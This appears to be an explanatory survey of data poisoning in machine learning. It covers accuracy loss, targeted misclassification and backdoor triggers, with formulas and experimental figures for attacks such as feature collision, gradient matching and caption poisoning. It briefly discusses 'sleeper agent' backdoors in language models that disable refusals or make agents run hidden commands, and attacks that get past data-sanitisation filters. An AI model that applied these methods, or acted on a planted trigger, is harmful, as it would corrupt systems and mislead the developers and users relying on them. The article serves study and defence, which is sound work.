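# Backdoor triggers and the other consequences of data poisoning: accuracy drop, misclassification and hidden activation

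## What is data poisoning, and what are its three listed consequences?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

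A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. During use, also called deployment or inference, the weights usually stay fixed and the model receives new inputs. A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or dog or parrot for a photograph. It learns from inputs paired with the right answers, called labels. A language model learns to continue text, mostly from enormous collections of web pages. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and on human judgements of its answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoned data can enter at any of these stages.

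*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could poison a spam filter without breaking into it or touching its code. The company floods people with spam containing a competitor's name. Because the filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, it comes to associate the name with spam and starts throwing away the competitor's genuine promotions.

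Each of those planted emails is a poisoned example, meaning a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, but published figures don't all use the same total. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses "poison-rate" for the share of images in a single class that the attacker replaces, and "effective-poisoning-rate" for the share of the whole training set. With ten classes of equal size, replacing 10% of the images in one class poisons 1% of the training set.

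### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

Poisoning happens before or during training, while other attacks target the finished model, sometimes with results that look similar. In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes a normally trained model get it wrong. Cina and colleagues give the example of printed stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign. They also describe a poisoning attack in which a yellow sticker makes the model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The evasion attacker has to find a sticker that already fools the model, whereas the poisoner can pick any sticker and manipulate training to make it work.

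In language models, data poisoning is usually confused with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a trained model reads. *What Is Data Poisoning?*, a guide from the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs to access, which is the training data for poisoning and the input stream for prompt injection. It adds that a defence against one may not stop the other. Elsewhere, the guide applies this distinction less strictly and counts planting malicious documents in a store that a model consults while answering, as in retrieval-augmented generation, as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify planting instructions in such documents as indirect prompt injection. Their boundary is more useful because deleting the document ends its influence on later answers, whereas deleting a poisoned example after training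 leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### The published lists

The three consequences come from a diagram in the undated Palo Alto Networks guide. It shows poisoned samples entering the training data and then a deployed service, from which three arrows lead to the labels "Accuracy drop", "Misclassifications" and "Backdoor triggering". A later list in the guide combines misclassification and degraded accuracy into one item, keeps hidden backdoors, and adds long-term contamination, erosion of trust, and biased or manipulated outputs. Long-term contamination is the survival of poison into later versions, and erosion of trust is an effect on people, so neither is a model behaviour. Biased output is a model behaviour, and it is an important addition for models that write text.

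The diagram's ancestry is uncertain. Its labels line up well with a division that is standard in the research literature, and that *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, defines as follows:

- Indiscriminate poisoning aims to maximise the model's errors on clean test samples, that is, on ordinary inputs.
- Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify a specific set of clean test samples.
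- Backdoor poisoning adds training samples that contain a particular pattern, the trigger, under a label of the attacker's choice, so that the model later assigns that label to any input containing the pattern.

Cina and colleagues use the same division, in the same order as the diagram. If the diagram is based on their work, "Misclassifications" is a loose name for targeted poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is another possible source, because this survey includes a picture of poisoning in the training phase affecting the testing phase. But it treats misclassification and lost accuracy as one effect, with the first producing the second, so anyone following it would have little reason to draw two arrows. Cina and colleagues are the more plausible source, though the only evidence is the resemblance.

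Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, categories inspired by a framework from Cina and others. They add model poisoning, where the attacker changes the weights directly and may not need the training data. Availability poisoning is indiscriminate and degrades the model on all samples until people can no longer rely on it. They class targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations because the model keeps working but gives the attacker's preferred answer on a limited set of inputs.

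Poisoning is fourth on the security organisation OWASP's list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* names degraded performance, biased or toxic content, and the exploitation of downstream systems as common risks. It discusses backdoors separately, warning that a model may behave normally until a trigger changes its behaviour, which makes it a "sleeper agent". An Anthropic study of backdoors that outlasted safety training also uses that phrase in its title. OWASP classifies all data poisoning as an integrity attack, which does not fit the NIST scheme. Its entry is also the broadest of the lists, because it covers users who accidentally disclose private information, even though nobody is trying to corrupt anything in that case.

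### Which inputs go wrong, and who decides when

The diagram's three labels name different kinds of things. A model's accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, so an accuracy drop consists of many misclassifications. Triggering a backdoor in a classifier also produces a misclassification. A real incident would therefore often fit two of the labels, and sometimes all three.

The cases are easier to separate by asking which inputs the model gets wrong and who decides when. Cina and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots, and their pictures show which inputs each attack affects. The classifier in effect draws a boundary through the space of possible images, with dogs on one side and parrots on the other. If an attacker swaps the labels on a batch of training images, the whole boundary tilts, and the model makes errors on dogs and parrots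 in general. In the targeted attack, the boundary stays almost where it was but bulges to take in one particular dog, which the model now calls a parrot. In the backdoor attack, the poisoned examples carry a yellow sticker and the label "parrot", and the model then classifies any dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot, including dogs the attacker has never seen.

The second question matters more for security. After indiscriminate poisoning, errors occur in ordinary use without anyone having to set them off. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses the victim input in advance, and the model fails whenever that input arrives, whoever sends it. The spam filter is an example, since the competitor sets off the failure, to its own harm, each time it sends a newsletter. With a backdoor, anyone who can put the trigger into an input can choose when the model fails. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*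 (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, uses this distinction to divide attacks into backdoor and triggerless ones, and notes that the backdoor attacker modifies data both in training and at the moment of use. Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and testing data.

| Kind of poisoning | Label in the Palo Alto Networks diagram | Which inputs go wrong | Who decides when |
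|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Accuracy drop | Ordinary inputs in general | Nobody; errors appear in normal use |
| Targeted | Misclassifications (probably) | Inputs chosen before training, with nothing added to them | Whoever submits a chosen input, often unknowingly |
| Backdoor | Backdoor triggering | Any input that contains the trigger | Whoever can supply the trigger |

Real cases can fit both of the last two rows. A trigger may be something that occurs without the attacker's help, such as a date, so the attacker sets the timing in advance and need not be present. The distinction is even less clear for language models. Vassilev and colleagues classify a phrase that switches off a model's refusals as a backdoor, but they classify a model that produces bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain trigger word as an example of targeted poisoning. The second example is also a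 backdoor by their own general definition. Their choice still makes some sense if the word is one that people type anyway, such as a company's name, because innocent users then set off the failure, much as they would in a targeted attack.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two measures recur in almost every experiment on backdoors. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Take a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

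$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The attacker's chosen behaviour is the payload, and in a classifier the payload is a target label $t$. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are test inputs whose correct label is not $t$, then

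$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x_j))=t]$$

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the experimenters first trained each model on clean data as a baseline. They then pasted a 3×3-pixel white square into the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen training images from classes other than 0, relabelled those images as class 0, and trained again at poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. They measured clean accuracy on the untouched test set and attack success rate on test images from the other classes, stamped with the same square.

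In this invented example, a poisoned model loses little accuracy on clean images but misclassifies most images that carry the trigger. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target is class 0. A clean model classifies 940 correctly and a poisoned model 936, so clean accuracy drops from 94.0% to 93.6%, a difference that could easily come from chance variation between training runs. When the trigger is added to the 900 images from the other nine classes, the clean model puts 9 of them (1%) in class 0 by ordinary error, while the poisoned model puts 855 there, an attack success rate of 95%.

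Leaving out the class 0 images matters because the clean model would label most of them class 0 with or without a sticker. If it did so for 94 of the 100, including them would raise its apparent attack success rate from 1% to 10.3%, even though it has no backdoor.

A backdoor attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high, as an open textbook from eCampusOntario points out. Indiscriminate poisoning that cut the correct answers from 940 to 700 of the 1,000 images would lower clean accuracy from 94% to 70%. A targeted attack on one of those images would change clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Attack success rate in this sense does not apply to a targeted attack because there is no trigger, so experimenters have to check how the model classifies the chosen image.

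### Models that write text or act

All of this assumes a fixed list of labels and one right answer per input, which a language model doesn't have. It could summarise an article in many acceptable ways and many bad ones, so "misclassification" is no longer the right word. In discussing classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues say that a backdoor causes misclassification, but their glossary uses the broader phrase "an adversary-selected behaviour", which covers anything a model can output.

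The two measures apply to the wider definition with little change. Instead of testing whether $f(T(x))=t$, an evaluator checks whether the response to a triggered prompt contains the payload, as judged by a person, a program or another model. Scores on ordinary tasks replace clean accuracy. The result depends partly on how strictly the judge applies the criterion, a source of error that classifier experiments do not have. The evaluator also needs to count how often the payload appears without the trigger, because language models sometimes write insecure code or poor summaries with no attacker involved.

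Some payloads change a model's behaviour without making its answers wrong. A model that answers a dangerous request after reading a secret phrase may answer it correctly, even though its developers trained it to refuse. Slanted output is even harder to score. Palo Alto Networks warns that poisoned data can shift a model's tone, sentiment or factual claims, possibly without producing any answer that a marker would call wrong.

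If a model can run commands or use other software, a backdoor can make it take harmful actions. OWASP lists bypassed authentication, stolen data and hidden command execution among the possible results of a backdoor. A wrong label does harm only if a person or a program acts on it, whereas an agent with access to a company's files can do harm directly. The amount of harm depends on the agent's permissions and on what the poisoned data trained it to do.

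## How far can poisoned data lower a model's overall accuracy?

Randomly wrong labels usually lower a classifier's accuracy much less than their share of the training data would suggest. Examples that an attacker has computed to reduce accuracy can do far more damage. In an early experiment on small classifiers, adding one crafted image to a hundred clean ones raised the error rate from at most 5% to at least 15%. Language models seem harder to degrade, although most researchers who have poisoned them had aims other than lowering accuracy.

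### How wrong labels move the boundary

Training looks for the weights that make the average error on the training data as small as possible. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. Training then seeks

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula is the same whether a label is true or false. Suppose a classifier has two classes, +1 and −1, and picks between them by the sign of a score $s$ that it computes for each input. With the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, which is a common choice, an example with a score of 3 and the correct label, +1, hardly affects the weights. If someone flips the label to −1, the example's effect on the weights becomes about 20 times as large and reverses direction.

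But correctly labelled examples nearby pull the score back. If 20% of the labels in a region are wrong, the two pulls balance at a score of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, where the model is less confident but still chooses the true class, giving it a probability of 80%. A model that could fit every region separately, with plenty of data in each, would make no new mistakes until the wrong labels in a region outnumbered the right ones. Real models have limited data and use the same weights for many regions, so bad labels in one region can shift the boundary in another.

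### Flipping labels at random

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Toshif Khan and Muhammad Abusaqer tested backdoors and label flipping. The backdoors mostly left clean accuracy near its baseline. The experiments used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), which both have ten classes and 28×28-pixel greyscale images. To flip labels, they gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label and left the images unchanged.

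They then trained three kinds of classifier on the corrupted data. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each class, and differ mainly in the loss they minimise. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, here 100, each of which sorts images by a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel brightness. Clean accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

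| Data and classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
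| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7.05 percentage points, about a third of the share of flipped labels. The random forest lost 0.75 points, or 15 of the 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the random forest's losses shrank as the poison rate rose, so much of that variation is probably chance. The experiments used a single fixed random seed, so there is no way to measure how much. A score that weights all ten classes equally fell about as far as accuracy did, which suggests that the damage was spread across the classes.

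Randomly flipping labels is an inefficient attack because it spreads the errors across all the wrong classes. When 20% of labels are flipped, about 80% of the 7s are still labeled 7, while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 2% of them.

The classifiers probably differ in how well they use that majority. Logistic regression fits 7,850 numbers (a weight for each of 784 pixels, plus a constant, for each of ten classes) to 8,000 images. It can therefore fit some of the individual bad labels, and each adjustment also changes the scores of other images. In a random forest, a mislabelled image mainly affects the few branches where it ends up, and trees grown from other random samples of the data can outvote the affected trees. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this explanation, and they caution that their result does not mean random forests are robust to poisoning in general.

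Neural networks also vary a good deal in how much accuracy they lose. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) tested networks with up to 40% of the training labels flipped. On MNIST, networks trained with the most noise-tolerant loss function lost very little accuracy, but on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, accuracy tended to fall as the noise grew. Part of the damage comes from cross-entropy, the loss function networks usually train with, which is the many-class version of the logistic loss. Under cross-entropy, examples continue to influence training strongly when the network assigns their labels a low probability. *Planning to Learn* (2026) describes a loss function that gives such examples little influence. On ResNet-50, a common image network, its advantage over cross-entropy grew from 3.3 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped to 7.3 points with 50%.

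### Poison computed to do the most damage

An attacker who knows how the victim trains can search for the examples that will do the most harm. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) states the search as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{val}}(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{tr}}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

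On the inner level, the developer trains on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ together with the poison $D_p$ and obtains the weights $\theta^*$. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the poison to make the model with those weights perform as badly as possible on a set of ordinary examples, $D_{\text{val}}$. This takes a lot of computation because every change to the poison changes the outcome of training, so checking each candidate exactly requires retraining the model.

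Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated how a trained SVM changes when one training point moves slightly, then moved that point step by step in the direction that raised the error fastest. They trained their SVMs on 100 images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attack began with an ordinary label flip, giving an image of one digit the other digit's label, and then altered the image. In the runs they show, the final image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above what the flip alone achieved. The alterations straightened the foot of a mislabelled 7, making it look more like a 1. These conditions favoured the attacker, because the training set was very small and the attacker knew every image in it.

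A developer might respond by deleting training examples that look odd. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage any attacker could still do after that. Let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poisoned examples per clean one, and $F$ the set of possible examples that the filter would let through. They define

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x, y)$$

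which is the average loss on the clean data plus the most that poison could add for those weights. Whatever the attacker does, the trained model's loss is at most about the smallest value that $U$ can take. The bound is approximate, because it assumes that the filter removes little important clean data and that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that with an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class, even 30% poison left an SVM's error at 4% or less on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. The certified upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%. The poison percentages are relative to the clean data, so 30% poison makes up 23% of the combined set. On IMDB film reviews, only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain many words that are irrelevant to the verdict, which makes poison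 easier to hide. Real filters have to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. When the researchers allowed for this, 30% poison distorted the filter, and the error on the digits reached 40%.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks that get past five such filters. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on spam detection in the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The older attacks tested in the paper all failed against the filters. One of the new attacks places many poisoned examples at almost the same point. A filter that deletes examples far from their neighbours then keeps the poisoned ones, because they are each other's neighbours. A person reading the data might still notice something unusual. The attacker in these experiments also knew the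 test set and the training procedure in advance.

All these attackers used approximate searches, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) notes that one earlier attack came without proof that it was the worst possible. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) sets up the problem so that any valid solution is a working attack, and also computes a guaranteed limit on the damage.

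### Deep networks

The worst of these results come from linear models, and deep networks have been harder to degrade. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) cites an earlier attack that used 3% poisoned data against ResNet-18, an image network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. That attack lowered accuracy by only 5.54 percentage points. The paper's own attack lowered it by 13.73 points, from 94.95%.

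They chose a damaged set of weights first and then looked for poison that would make training stop there. Training can settle only where the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. If $g_c$ is the average pull of the clean data at the damaged weights and $g_p$ the average pull of the poison, the attacker needs

$$g_c + \varepsilon g_p = 0$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, each poisoned example needs a large gradient in the required direction, and the usual losses limit how large that can be. Below some value of $\varepsilon$, no poisoned data can produce the target weights. For their damaged ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues estimate this threshold at 1.29 poisoned images per clean image. The threshold applies only to that set of weights, and 3% poison was enough to reach other weights that lowered accuracy by 13.73 points.

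The result also depends on what the attacker can submit. On MNIST, the same attack lowered a small network's accuracy by 9.55 points when pixel values could go beyond the range of the real images, and by 5.87 points when they couldn't. The CIFAR-10 figure probably also comes from images without this limit, so an attacker who can only submit valid image files should expect a smaller drop.

An attacker who can alter every training image can lower accuracy much more easily. Researchers study this case as a way to protect pictures from unwanted use. The owner changes the pictures almost imperceptibly to turn them into "unlearnable examples", from which a model learns little of use. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on such images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below the result with the originals, even though the training method was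 meant to counteract the changes.

The effect weakens quickly when the training set also contains unaltered images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) compares models trained on mixed data with models trained on only the clean part, and reports that existing methods protect data less when only some of it is altered. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a new method lowered accuracy only slightly when 10% to 30% of the images were altered. At those rates, altering images does little more harm than leaving them out.

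### Language models

Random noise in the training data does surprisingly little harm to a language model. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on web text mixed with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens (words or pieces of words). They then measured the loss on clean text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. It rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

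Their explanation is that gibberish and real text hardly overlap. A flipped label attaches a wrong answer to a real image, whereas random tokens only show the model what follows strings that never appear in real documents. The model can therefore learn from the gibberish without its predictions for real sentences changing much. Anyone hoping to ruin a language model by publishing random nonsense, as some activists might, would need an enormous amount of it.

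Loss on clean text may not reflect all the damage, though the evidence for this is weak. When Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrow band of tokens, the loss rose less than with uniform noise, but average accuracy on four text-classification tasks fell from 71.16% to 69.78%. They measured this accuracy with a simple linear classifier on top of the language model, and the drop disappeared when they used a slightly more complex classifier.

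Readable but poor text does more harm, at least in large amounts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on mixtures of short, popular tweets, which they counted as junk, and long, unpopular ones. On a test of school science questions, with the model writing out its reasoning, accuracy was 72.1% with no junk, 71.2% with 20% junk, 69.3% with 50% and 57.2% with only junk. When they defined junk by its content instead, for example as clickbait, even 80% junk caused no drop on that test.

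Small amounts of deliberate poison have had little effect on general scores. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, which were meant to make the models insert chosen names, places or years when doing one kind of writing task. On three general benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4. These differences may overstate the poison's effect, because the originals had not gone through the same fine-tuning.

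*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) compares poisoned and clean fine-tuning for one model, Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, kept more of its original ability than the version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large loss from poisoning.

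Other attacks also cause harm while leaving benchmark scores stable. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a targeted attack on reasoning models succeeded more than 80% of the time at a 2% poison rate, and benchmark scores stayed stable.

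None of these attackers was trying to lower overall accuracy, and a visible drop would have exposed most of them. Their experiments are good evidence that a model with normal average accuracy can still be poisoned, but they show little about how far accuracy would fall if an attacker used the same 1% or 2% of the data to lower it.

### Visible, but easy to misread

The accuracy drop from indiscriminate poisoning is still the easiest of the three consequences to detect, because it affects the ordinary inputs that every developer tests. A reasonably large clean test set will reveal a large drop, even if the tester knows nothing about a trigger or a chosen victim. Cina and colleagues point out that such attacks therefore rarely suit someone who supplies a customer with a finished model, since the model would fail the customer's validation. They also describe poisoning that makes a model less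 fair, slower or more energy-intensive while preserving its accuracy, which an accuracy test would miss.

Developers need a point of comparison to notice a drop in accuracy. The poisoned logistic regression in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment scored 83.00% on MNIST, and their clean linear SVM scored 84.00%. A developer who had seen only the poisoned model could reasonably conclude that logistic regression isn't very good at recognizing digits. A test set from the same contaminated source would also make accuracy scores misleading, since a perfect classifier would score 80% if 20% of the test labels were wrong.

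Even a confirmed drop in accuracy doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data. Random label flipping can look exactly like careless labelling. Ru and colleagues note that ordinary decoding errors can turn web pages into gibberish, and the junk that Xing and colleagues used came from ordinary Twitter users. Accuracy in use can also fall through drift, when new inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. This happens to a spam filter when spammers change their wording.

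Drift is the easier explanation to check. A model whose weights have not changed will score as well as before on an old, trusted test set, while a model retrained on poisoned data will score worse. This test can't distinguish poisoning from accidental errors in the data, since both lower the score. To tell them apart, an investigator has to examine the bad examples and find out where they came from. Tight clusters like those Koh and colleagues used to get past filters would be one clue to poisoning, because independent mistakes are unlikely to cluster where they do the most harm.

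## How can poisoned data make a model get one chosen input wrong?

A targeted attack must shift the model's decision boundary so that one unaltered input, called the target, falls on the wrong side. In experiments on image classifiers, attacks have succeeded with one to several hundred poisoned images, but many published attacks work poorly when the victim trains the model in an ordinary way.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe, and can change a small part of the training data but not the picture of the bag. The simplest method would be to add that picture to the training set with the label "safe". Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so the model would probably memorise the error. But a person checking the labels would notice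 it, so researchers have concentrated on clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a human.

### Feature collision

Most of an image classifier's layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the image shows. The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary through the space of features. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this.

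The attacker takes an ordinary picture from the class that the target should end up in, such as a dog, and changes it slightly until its features nearly match those of the target, such as a fish. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $t$ is the target and $b$ is the dog picture, the poison is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term draws the features towards the target's, the second keeps the pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Anyone who looks at the result will label it "dog".

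Suppose each image has only two features, $u$ and $v$, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Dogs cluster around $(-2, 0)$ and fish around $(2, 0)$, and a clean model separates them with the vertical line $u = 0$. The target fish is at $(1, 2)$, some way from the other fish, and the poison is very close to it at $(1, 1.9)$. The poison is labeled "dog" but lies on the fish side of the line. Training can correct this error by tilting the line to $u = 0.6v$. The poison is then on the dog side, because its $u$ of 1 is less than $0.6 \times 1.9 = 1.14$, and the two clusters stay on their own sides. But the target is now on the dog side too, since 1 is also less than $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. Training doesn't correct this new error because the target is not in the training set.

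Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, where a developer keeps the feature layers of an existing network fixed and trains only the last layer. They used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, and added a single poisoned one. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and it always worked. The boundary between the two classes rotated by 23 degrees on average. Accuracy was 99.5% before the attack and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test images, one of which was presumably the target.

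Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up contributed a lot to the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attacker also knew exactly which feature layers the victim would use.

A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained the whole network. In a CIFAR-10 test with an aeroplane as the target and a frog as the poison, training changed the earlier layers until the poison's features resembled those of other frogs again. The target's features stayed with the aeroplanes, and the final decision boundary hardly moved. To keep the poison and target together, the researchers blended a copy of the target at 30% opacity into each of 50 different images. Training could not separate the target from all 50, so its features moved with theirs into the wrong class. The attack made the model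 classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. With aeroplanes and frogs, it succeeded on 53% of random targets and on 70% of the aeroplanes that the model had been least sure about.

A poisoned image that has nearly the same features as the target in one network may have very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) presents an attack for cases where the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. It places several poisoned images around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. Any flat boundary that puts all the poisoned images in one class must then put the target in that class too.

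### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues targeted the training process directly. At each step, training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which it reads off from a list of slopes called the gradient. If the target were in the training set with the wrong label, it would contribute some gradient $g_t$. The attacker can't put it there, but can alter correctly labelled images until their gradients $g_i$ add up to something that points the same way. The search minimises

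$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot \sum_i g_i}{\|g_t\|\,\|\sum_i g_i\|}$$

which is zero when the two directions are identical. A developer who then trains on these images also lowers the loss for the target's wrong label, without ever having seen the target. The attacker computes the match for only one set of weights, taken from a clean model, and relies on it holding roughly for the weights that the victim's training passes through.

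On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on this data gave the target image the chosen wrong label 90% of the time, while feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same set-up. On ImageNet, altering only 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time. Creating the ImageNet poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The percentages are rough because each experiment used only about ten targets.

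The attackers also tried one target on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without showing customers how. The wrong label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them. The attackers used larger changes here, of up to 32 levels.

### Three captions in three million

The crude method becomes practical again when nobody checks the labels. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models like OpenAI's CLIP. Developers train these models' image and text networks together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar features. The trained model classifies a new picture by finding the description, such as "a photo of a basketball", that best matches it.

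The attackers paired the target image with captions that described something else. With three such pairs in a dataset of three million, a poison rate of 0.0001%, the model assigned the target image to the attackers' chosen class, out of 1,000, 40% of the time. With 15 pairs in 15 million, it did so 20% of the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate than a clean one.

The attacker has to pair the image with many different captions. Training can make a false pair match by moving the image's features towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's features towards the image's. With many captions, moving the one image's features is simpler than moving every caption's.

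The poison rate is far lower than the roughly 0.05% to 1% of the training data that the clean-label attacks needed, but this task is easier because the training data contained the target image itself. A clean-label attacker has to imitate that image's effect with other pictures.

### Under more realistic conditions

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested how much the reported success of attacks depended on favourable conditions. In a reconstruction of one of its original set-ups, feature collision worked 92% of the time. Success fell to 51% when the victim used data augmentation, a routine step that randomly flips and crops training images. It fell to 7% when the experimenters mirrored the target image instead. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object, such as a car, because a camera will rarely capture it exactly as it appears in the attacker's picture.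 Some of the supposedly clean poison images were also visibly damaged, including one of an unrecognisable cat.

The benchmark then ran the attacks under the same rules, with 1% of the data poisoned and changes of at most 8 brightness levels. Bullseye polytope is a later attack that also surrounds the target with poison. Success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were as follows:

| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
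|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope (surrounding the target) | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0 |

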